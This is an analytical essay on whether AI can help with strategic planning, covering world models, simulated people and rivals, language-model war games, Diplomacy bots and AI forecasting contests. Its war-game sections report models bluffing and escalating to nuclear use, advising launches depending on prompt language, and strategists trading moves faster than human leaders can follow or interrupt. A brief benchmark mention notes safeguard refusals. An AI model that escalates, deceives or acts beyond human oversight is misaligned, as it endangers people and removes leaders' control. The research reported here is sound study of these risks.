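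The assumption that the agent can return to any situation is a strong one for strategic planning. A bankrupt firm can't return to its starting position, and nobody builds the same factory a hundred times. Rivals also change their habits, so the probabilities don't stay fixed. Finally, the theorem is about general agents, whereas a planner could be excellent at entering forklift markets without having learned enough to pursue other goals.

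The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or that anyone can build such an agent for business or war. If anything, it makes the forecast harder to fulfill, because Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model, an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks it hasn't practiced.

### Language models as simulators

A language model is trained on text about far more situations than any specially built simulator could cover. A planner could describe a situation and an action in words and use the model to predict what happens next.

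Language models can predict the results of actions quite well in simple settings, especially after training. *From Word to World* (2025) tested this in several text environments. In SciWorld, which contains simple science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three. Open models trained on records from the environments reached 98% in SciWorld and 99% in ALFWorld, a household environment. In WebShop, an online shop with much less predictable responses, models that were only prompted stayed in the mid-50s even with examples. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes the large gap between prompted and specially trained models as one of the field's most consistent findings.

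*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tested 20 newer models on 1,632 harder tasks from software, business tools, games, mathematics and dialogue. In each task, the model saw a history of actions and results and had to predict the result of one more action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6%, and the runner-up scored 28.1%. Four Claude models lost points because their safeguards refused between 668 and 1,309 tasks each. Two models built to simulate text environments came 15th and 19th, which suggests that training on one set of environments may not carry over to others.

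Models did worst when an action affected something it didn't mention. For example, deleting a customer from a database might also cancel that customer's orders. The average success rate was 43.5% for actions that changed nothing and 5.1% for actions with such side effects. Most of the tasks with side effects also required tracking a long history, so the side effects may not explain the whole difference. In the 952 tasks that combined side effects with a relevant event more than 40 turns back, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 33.5% of the time, and the other models' median success rate was 2.2%.

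Those are the effects a strategist most needs to predict, since building a factory may lead a rival to sign contracts with customers the plan never mentions. But the benchmark is stricter than planning, because a model fails if it gets any required value wrong, even one that wouldn't change a decision. GPT-6 Astra's large lead suggests that these failures aren't a fixed limit of language models.

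### Can agents use a simulator well?

A planner with an accurate simulator still has to decide what to simulate and how to interpret the results. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-5, on four kinds of tasks, including navigation and a box-pushing puzzle. The models could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before doing it for real.

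Access to this perfect simulator made six of the nine models worse, by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. One stayed the same, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by only 1 and 2 points. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of cases. Other models used it constantly but kept planning without making progress. Qian and colleagues found that requiring agents to simulate every action made their results even worse.

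Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. AlphaZero doesn't have this problem because a fixed search procedure determines what to simulate and how to combine the results. A forklift planner could have a similar procedure built in. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, may also be better at using simulators.

A harder test uses a simulator that may be wrong. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), an agent had to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat, and how quickly it loses heat to the air. The agent saw the data from one heating experiment, designed up to four more, and fitted a simulator to the results. For each property, it then gave a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks, the simulator lacked part of the real physics, such as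 a glued joint inside the plate. In one example, the simulator's best fit looked nearly perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low.

| Model, at its default setting | Share of ranges containing the true value when physics was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
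| Three open-weight models | 20–38% |

The two best models designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was nearly correct, for example by heating the plate gently. They didn't succeed by giving wide ranges. GPT-6 Astra's estimates were typically off by about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it didn't identify what was missing.

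The other models had more trouble correcting for the flaw than recognizing it. When Claude Opus 5.5 identified the missing physics, its ranges still missed the true value 23% of the time. Asking models for wider ranges didn't help. At its highest settings, Claude Opus 5.5 improved more than tenfold on a score that rewards narrow, correct ranges, but needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning.

So the best current systems can sometimes get accurate answers from a wrong model, which is encouraging for the forecast. But Weston and colleagues' agents could easily run real experiments, and gentle experiments were enough to measure the properties they needed to know. The forklift maker could also start gently, by selling a few hundred machines in one port. Its simulator might predict those sales very well, because an entry that small wouldn't provoke the rival. The firm still wouldn't know how the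 rival would respond if it built a factory.

### LeCun's case for learned world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models are the wrong foundation for planning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns a world model largely by observation and uses it to search for actions that lead to a good outcome. The model would predict an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out whatever is irrelevant or unpredictable, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

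LeCun's design is also hierarchical. Lower levels predict the near future in detail, and higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A high-level plan sets subgoals for the levels below, as in Russell's account of a traveler who plans a flight before planning the walk to the station. LeCun thinks that language models lack much of this ability because they learn mainly from text, which leaves out much of what people and animals learn by watching and acting.

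The simulation lemma supports the hierarchical part of the argument. Five years is about 1,826 daily steps but only 20 quarterly ones. If each prediction is off by at most 0.01, the corrected limit on the error is about 95% of the maximum payoff with daily steps and 9% with quarterly ones. But predicting a whole quarter to within 0.01 is much harder than predicting a day that accurately. The broad description must also keep the details that matter, and the planner may not know in advance which those are.

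Some learned models now predict abstract descriptions, including the ones Tian and colleagues tested. A planner could use the tested models to plan movements through a door or the placement of a cube, but the tests covered only 25 actions at a time, and longer searches often made the plans worse. Abstract predictions evidently don't prevent a planner from exploiting the model's mistakes.

The reply to LeCun is that language models already contain usable world models, and results on ALFWorld and SciWorld support this for simple, structured environments. It is less surprising given Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent that becomes good at many long tasks must learn a world model, even if nobody designs one. But they see the theorem as a reason to build explicit models, as LeCun proposes, because an agent trained without one still faces the difficulty of learning how the world works.

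For the forklift maker, a language model is a more promising starting point than a video model, because contracts, prices and company histories are mostly recorded in words and numbers. A system trained on video might learn how a forklift moves without learning why a warehouse operator would sign a four-year contract. But language models still have great difficulty tracking the indirect effects of an action, so the planner would need to check their predictions against real sales and revise the model when a customer does something it didn't predict.

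## Can machines simulate people and rivals well enough to plan around them?

Much of the forklift maker's plan depends on what other people do, such as warehouse managers who might change suppliers and the rival firm's directors. Because language models learn from so much writing about human behavior, researchers have used them to simulate individuals, populations and national leaders. These simulations predict the average answers of large groups fairly well. They are much less reliable at predicting how a few particular people will respond to something new, which is what a strategist usually needs to know.

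### Simulated individuals

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. To simulate each participant, the team gave a language model the interview transcript and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

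On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, the simulations' answers matched the real person's about 69% of the time. People repeated their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the team scored the simulations at 85% of the achievable accuracy (0.69 / 0.81). Simulations based only on a few demographic facts and the person's politics reached 71% on the same scale. The interview improved accuracy, but a very short description was enough for most of it.

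The simulations did less well in economic games, where people divide money or decide whether to trust a partner. Their correlation with real behavior was 0.66, again adjusted for people's inconsistency. The team also repeated five published experiments, and the same four of the five effects appeared in both the real participants and the simulations.

In a harder test in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people who had already answered hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins were 75% accurate, but twins based on demographic facts alone were just as accurate. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with the people's, at about 0.2, although detailed personal information did improve the correlation.

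Twins can score high on accuracy and low on correlation. If most managers rate a new forklift 4, 5 or 6 out of 7, a twin that always answers 5 will be close for nearly everyone, but it won't help the firm find the managers who would buy. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people's answers.

### Averages, individuals and untried actions

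Suppose 60 of 100 warehouse managers would switch to the new forklift. A simulation that picks 60 managers at random to switch gets the total right, but on average it is right about only 52 of the 100 individuals. A simulation that predicts that everybody will switch is right about 60 individuals but overestimates sales by two thirds. Which simulation is better depends on whether the firm is choosing the size of its plant or deciding whom to visit.

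The firm can't learn from either total what would happen if it raised its prices. To predict that, the simulation has to get the change right as well as the starting point. Language models have predicted changes surprisingly well in surveys. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments, in which researchers gave people different messages and compared their answers. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4 was trained. The model tended to overestimate the effects, which matters little for ranking two advertisements but a lot for choosing the size of a factory. The experiments also measured survey answers, which cost people nothing to give, whereas changing the supplier of a warehouse's whole fleet is expensive.

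Simulating more people doesn't correct errors that the simulated people share. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI policy analysis, cites research showing that the opinions of role-playing models converge too much and misrepresent the groups they are meant to reflect. It also cites a review of 35 studies that used simulated people, 15 of which judged the simulations only by whether the behavior looked plausible. *GPS-Bench* itself reconstructs political actors from the public record and scores them against what the real actors did, which is a better test because a simulated rival can behave plausibly and still not act as the real one would.

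*SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a system that can follow simulated people over time. One run followed 19,235 of them for 15 steps and needed about 275,000 calls to a language model. One of the system's sources of personal profiles matches real populations only one characteristic at a time, so it could have the right share of old people and the right share of rural people but the wrong share of people who are both. *SocioVerse2* leaves open how closely a model playing a person reproduces that person's actual decisions.

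Simulated people are therefore a reasonable way to forecast demand from thousands of small buyers, especially if the firm can check the forecast against a trial in one port. The rival's decision is harder to simulate because it depends on perhaps a dozen directors. Their mistakes and quirks won't average out, and none of them is likely to agree to a two-hour interview.

### War games with language models as leaders

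War games have the same difficulty, because a crisis can depend on a handful of leaders. In these games, people play the leaders of states or armies in an invented crisis. Military staffs use them partly because there are few real crises to study. If language models could replace the players, a planner could run thousands of games overnight.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed with details of the scenario. The players in the models' simulated discussions were implausibly agreeable. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions.

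That last result is a serious problem for a planner. The forklift maker needs to know how a cautious rival's response would differ from an aggressive one's, and these simulations would have treated the two alike. But these were GPT-4-generation models, and newer ones may play a character more convincingly.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more elaborate game with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns altogether. Each turn went as follows:

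1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. Both actions took effect at once, so neither side could wait to see what the other did. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had "made" the move knew it was an accident.

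The models bluffed, reasoned about each other's beliefs and tried to protect their reputations. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and that 76% of games included threats of strategic nuclear attack.

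Deadlines changed the models' behavior a great deal. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. A planner that had studied GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have expected a passive opponent and badly misjudged how it would play with one.

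### Do these games show how states behave?

Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide evidence about language models but almost none about people. In their view, the purpose of a war game is to study human judgment under pressure, including the arguments within a team and the reasons players give afterward, so replacing the people defeats that purpose.

They also suggest that the models' aggression comes from their training text. Writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war after limited use of nuclear weapons. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use these weapons, because deterrence requires others to believe them, but express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would therefore learn a harsher picture of leaders than the private record would support. Similarly, a model's business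 news data may include many announcements that a firm will defend its market "at any cost", but few records of the meetings where directors decided not to.

League and Dawson (2026) suggest in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the aggression may come from the design of the games. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The crisis ended without war, even when one side had additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, so comparing the two studies can't identify what made the difference. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying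 the goals and the form of the moves separately.

Running the same model more often measures its tendencies more precisely but doesn't show whether people share them. League and Dawson also found that the model sometimes seemed to be repeating history. In their Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A planner using that simulator would be confident about the invasion because it happened in every run, even though the model may have been repeating history rather than responding to the game.

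*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the prompt alone could change a model's decision. The model advises Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in its contest with Beta, which has none and can't retaliate. Nine rounds are already written, and the model chooses only Alpha's last move. Launching always wins, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent tested nine models 30 times in each combination of situation and language. The table shows how often five of them advised a launch when Alpha was about to win anyway.

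| Model | English | Japanese | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet advised launching 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, showed no language effect and advised launching in most runs.

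The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Sonnet was given an English prompt and told to reason in English, it advised launching 93% of the time in the situation where Alpha was already winning. When it was given the same prompt and told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Without either instruction, the rate was 40%.

These results describe the models rather than Japanese attitudes to nuclear weapons. Alpha was the same invented country in every language, and French made Sonnet more restrained but Gemini Pro less so. Touchent suggests that the Japanese text in the training data may carry associations with Hiroshima's victims. A planner that used one of these models to simulate a government could get opposite forecasts from two faithful translations of the same briefing.

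### A third player and the risk of war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game to test ideas from international relations. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the others do nothing, peace, a war in which both sides attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games in each of four settings, for a total of 320 games.

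| Setting | Games that ended in war |
| --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, able to send public messages | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, which fits the theory that a world with several great powers is less stable than a world with two. However, some increase would occur even if no agent became more aggressive, because one attack is enough to end the peace and a third agent might also attack. If every agent attacked independently with the same probability, a war rate of 65% with two agents would imply about 79% with three. That calculation probably overstates the effect, since the models differed in aggressiveness and often attacked together. The agents' private reasoning also shifted toward striking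 first, but the 16.3 points don't measure how much more each agent feared the others.

The ten-period result follows a textbook argument. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last period, so nobody can expect peace then. That removes the reason to hold back in the ninth period, and so on back to the first. Yet people in laboratory versions of such games often cooperate for much of the game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might simulate people poorly in a strategic game. The model may fail to find the strategic move, which a better model or prompt could correct. Or it may find that move when people would do something else, in which case improving its strategy won't make the simulation more accurate.

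Chupilkin sensibly presents the games as an inexpensive way to test theories and suggest hypotheses, and doesn't claim that the results carry over to states. A planner can use them to discover responses it hadn't considered, such as a rival's long-term contracts, and then look for other evidence of how likely each response is. It shouldn't treat 81.3%, or any other rate from these games, as the probability that real leaders will go to war.

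### When the rival also relies on a model

The objection that these games show only how models behave becomes weaker if leaders start following models' advice. League and Dawson point out that a government might predict its adversary better if it knew which AI systems the adversary used and for which decisions. In the extreme case, a planner could run a copy of the rival's adviser. The planner would still need to know the prompt, the private information the adviser received and whether the directors would follow the advice. Touchent's results suggest that even small differences in the prompt can matter.

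In *AI as Strategist* (2026), the political scientist Michael Mazarr considers a future in which most states work this way. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several strategy scenarios and then discuss the lessons. He concludes that AI strategists might exchange dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, and that models can escalate toward conflict even when they identify that danger. Human leaders might be unable to follow the exchange, or afraid to interrupt it. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of trials with a few models, so his ideas about AI strategy are still hypotheses.

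If he is right about the speed, rivals would be harder to simulate. A forecast of how a rival will respond this quarter is less useful if the rival can respond, observe the result and change course the same day.

### When people change their habits

Even a simulation that matches the past perfectly can fail when the planner acts on it. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data depend partly on the policies in force when the data were collected. People form habits around those policies, so a new policy can change the habits. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

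The best-known case is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In older data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they included it in their wages and prices, and in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

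The forklift maker could make the same mistake with discounts. Suppose it sells 1,000 forklifts a quarter at a profit of $15,000 each. It has twice cut prices by $4,000 without warning, and each time it sold 1,500 forklifts that quarter at a profit of $11,000 each. A model trained on these records predicts a profit of $16.5 million in a quarter with a discount and $15 million in a quarter without one. The planner therefore recommends a discount every second quarter, for an expected profit of $31.5 million per half-year.

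After a year, customers have noticed the pattern and wait for the discounts. The firm now sells 600 forklifts at full price and 1,400 at the lower one, for a profit of $24.4 million. It would have made $30 million without discounts. The model was right about both past discounts, and more records of unexpected discounts would only have made it more confident.

The probability that a discount leads to high sales depends on the firm's whole policy as well as on the discount, because customers respond differently to a surprise discount than to a regular one. The simulation lemma doesn't help here, since it compares a model with a world whose probabilities stay fixed.

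Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations, which should be more stable than their habits. A simulated manager who wants to spend as little as possible over five years would soon learn to wait for the discounts. Language models might make this easier, since a planner can describe the new policy in words and ask simulated customers how they would respond. But a customer asked only about today's price will miss the pattern of discounts, so the planner has to simulate customers who remember and learn from earlier quarters.

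The same problem is worse with rivals. Customers adapt because waiting saves them money, but a rival may study the firm's habits to exploit them. The best evidence about the rival, such as how it treated earlier entrants, comes from its dealings with firms that behaved differently and may have worried it less.

### Why equilibrium play gives no guarantee

The guarantee that protects an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game like Stratego can disappear when there are more players.

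In a game where three firms each name a partner, two firms that name each other share a contract worth $30 million, and the third gets nothing. This outcome is an equilibrium because no firm can do better by changing its choice alone, so the third firm can play its part in an equilibrium and still earn nothing. No strategy guarantees it more, because the other two can always choose each other. Its result depends on persuading one of them, which requires understanding what they want and whom they trust.

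Two players can also have trouble when their interests partly overlap. Suppose the forklift maker and its rival can each concentrate on ports or on warehouses, with these profits in millions of dollars (the firm's profit comes first):

| | Rival chooses ports | Rival chooses warehouses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm chooses ports | −10, −10 | 40, 60 |
| Firm chooses warehouses | 60, 40 | −10, −10 |

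The game has two equilibria in which the firms take different markets, and each firm prefers the one that gives it the warehouse market. If both act on that preference, they end up in the same market and lose money. A planner that refined its strategy by playing against copies of itself might settle on either equilibrium, with no way to determine which one the real rival expects.

### What human data added in Diplomacy

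Diplomacy is a board game built around this problem. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. A player usually needs allies to advance, but no agreement is binding.

In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program to play a version of Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. It learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version. In the full game, it did poorly against six programs that had learned from human games, and one of those programs did even worse against six copies of the self-trained program. The two kinds of program had apparently learned incompatible ways to play. The team concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman performance in games with people.

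Their next method kept the program's play close to human play. It trained one network to imitate people, then searched for moves with a penalty for departing from that network's choices. If u(a) is the expected payoff of a move and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose it, the program's probability for the move is proportional to

τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ)

The constant λ sets how much weight human habits get. Suppose people in some position support their ally 80% of the time and betray it 20% of the time, and the search assigns a value of 0.30 to support and 0.34 to betrayal. With λ = 0.1, the program betrays its ally about 27% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so about 93% of the time. The program used the same formula to predict the other players, treating them as people who notice good moves but also have habits.

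The formula resembles the one that keeps Ataraxos close to its trained policy, but this one keeps the program close to human behavior. It made the program favor the conventions that people follow over others that might also work. In a tournament of 200 games without messages, against 62 people ranging from beginners to experts, two versions of the program ranked first and third.

In November 2022, the same company, by then called Meta, announced Cicero, which could also negotiate. It learned from about 125,000 online games, some 40,000 of which included the players' messages. Each turn, it predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, used those predictions to help choose its own moves, and wrote messages to fit its plan. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of players who had played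 more than one game.

Cicero was a very strong player among people of mixed ability, which is a lesser achievement than beating the best players. Its strength may have come mainly from tactics. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) studied about two dozen games between Cicero and people and found that it usually won but was worse than people at persuasion and deception.

Diplomacy's rules are exact, so Cicero needed human games only to learn how people behave, such as which promises they keep and when they expect betrayal. The forklift maker has no such rules, so it also has to estimate the effects of its moves. Cicero had 125,000 games to learn from, while the forklift maker may find a few dozen cases of a firm entering a market with one dominant rival. Very few of those cases will include what the directors said to each other in private.

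## Does searching far more data let machines foresee what people cannot?

The forklift maker can't listen to its rival's directors, but it can search the public record for signs of what they will do. Machines can read far more of that record than people can. Forecasting contests test how much this helps, because they score predictions against what later happened. By autumn 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence that AI systems can foresee things people can't.

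### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models that a program guides through a research routine. Suppose the forklift maker asks whether its rival will cut prices by at least 10% within six months. A typical system works as follows:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the rival can afford a price cut and whether its contracts allow one.
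2. It searches for documents on each, reads them and uses what it learns to choose the next search.
3. It looks for a base rate, which is how often the same thing happened in similar cases. If dominant firms cut prices after 9 of 30 earlier market entries, the base rate is 30%, and the system adjusts that figure for whatever is unusual about this rival.
4. It repeats the process several times and combines the estimates, because a single run can miss an important document.
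5. It calibrates the result, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how a system from the start-up FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%, because several unlikely things would all have to happen, including the development of a defense against more than 200 viruses and its wide use by the public. Four independent conditions with a 50% chance each would give a similar figure (0.5^4 ≈ 6%).

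The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured what each step contributed to a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system scored 0.123 without search, 0.118 with search in a single run, and 0.114 with search and an average of ten runs, where lower is better. Having another model read the ten estimates and give its own did worse than averaging them, because that model gave outliers too much weight. Adding a supervisor that ran new searches to settle disagreements among the estimates improved the score to 0.1125.

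Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the last step multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. The finished system scored 0.108. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, scored 0.111 on the same questions, which is not a significant difference.

### How do these systems compare with the best people?

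Alur and colleagues mostly used questions whose answers were already known, so a search could turn up an article written after the event. They estimated that this affected under 2% of search results and barely changed the score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, still advises caution about such tests and recommends contests about future events instead.

ForecastBench, one of these, has dataset questions, about regularly updated figures such as share prices, and market questions, which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best language model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems' scores no longer differed significantly from the superforecasters', according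 to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the start-up Cassi AI also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the benchmark has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many AI systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

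Entrants also receive the current market price with market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of 527 entrants would have scored better by copying that price. No entrant reliably beat it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with selected experts called Pro Forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of Pros outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one lead was within the margin of error. Pros were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

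On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions covered four months and included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and new limits on data centers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

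The cup is weaker evidence than a match against a team of Pros because the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. The cup's scoring also rewards forecasts that stay close to the truth for a long time, which may favor a bot that can update every answer daily. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such wins to exhibition games.

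For strategic planning, the difference in cost between human and AI forecasts may matter more than any difference in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A planner with a thousand subquestions could afford an AI forecast for each one, but would need about $10 million to ask superforecasters.

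### How much does searching add?

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* by asking eight models 287 yes-or-no questions about events that were still undecided on July 1, 2026. Each model answered without search, with an archive of about 20 million news pages, with web search that withheld later information, and with both. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50.

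| Model | No search | Archive and web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Search helped all eight models. The archive alone, which contained nothing published after July 1, provided about four fifths of the gain, so most of the gain can't have come from leaked answers. On 54 questions with a matching prediction market, every model did worse than the market price when it couldn't search, but the best three did slightly better than the market when they could. Even GPT-6 Astra's error, though, was only about 31% lower than the error from answering 50% to every question.

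Models that read more pages per question gained more, while giving a model more documents to search had less effect. Adding the web to the archive did not significantly change any model's overall score, and *Hindcast* (2026) found that the benefit of its archive leveled off well before a model had access to all of it. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 somewhat older models as events unfolded. Models that recorded more of the relevant new evidence tended to improve more, and the number of searches was a much weaker predictor of improvement.

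On 41 of Wang and colleagues' questions, the models on average did worse than a constant 50% forecast without search and better with it. Search misled them on 11 questions, and on another 76 they did worse than 50% both with and without it. A wide search of the public record mostly recovers what people already believe, so it's least useful when everyone is wrong. In one case, every published forecast overestimated a film's opening ticket sales, and the models found those forecasts and repeated the mistake.

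### The floor on accuracy

Some errors would remain even if a forecaster knew the true probability of every event. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecast is q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the lowest possible expected score, and the second is the penalty for a forecast that differs from p. When p is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.22, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. It would take more than 300 independent questions like this one to show reliably that a forecaster who answers 0.7 is better than one who answers 0.6, which helps explain why contests have trouble separating the best entrants.

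New information can lower the best expected score by changing the probability. If the forklift maker read its rival's board minutes, the chance of a price cut might rise from 70% to 95%, and the best expected score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. Error is therefore "irreducible" only for a given set of facts.

A difference of 0.01 can be worth a lot to someone who bets often. If a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, a trader who knows that the chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents, or 17%, before fees. The trader still loses 30% of the time, but the profit becomes fairly dependable across a thousand independent bets. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, but that was the sixth-best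 return in the site's history and is a poor guide to what a typical user could expect.

The forklift maker decides only once whether to build a factory, so a better forecast raises its profit only if it changes that decision. Given the profits in the first forklift example, building earns more on average than buying the local manufacturer when the chance of a price cut is below 44%. If the true chance is 50%, a forecast of 40% leads the firm to build and costs it $12 million on average. A forecast of 20% when the true chance is 30% costs nothing, because building is the better choice at either figure.

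### Rich data and poor predictions

In the Fragile Families Challenge, a great deal of data helped very little. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave researchers records of 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

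In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many using machine learning. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

The result reflects the methods of 2017 and doesn't prove that the outcomes were unknowable. Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families and attributed the poor predictions partly to events and circumstances missing from the data, and partly to the difficulty of learning complicated patterns from a few thousand cases. The second problem is worse for the forklift maker, which has only a few dozen earlier market entries to learn from.

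### Are people already near the limit?

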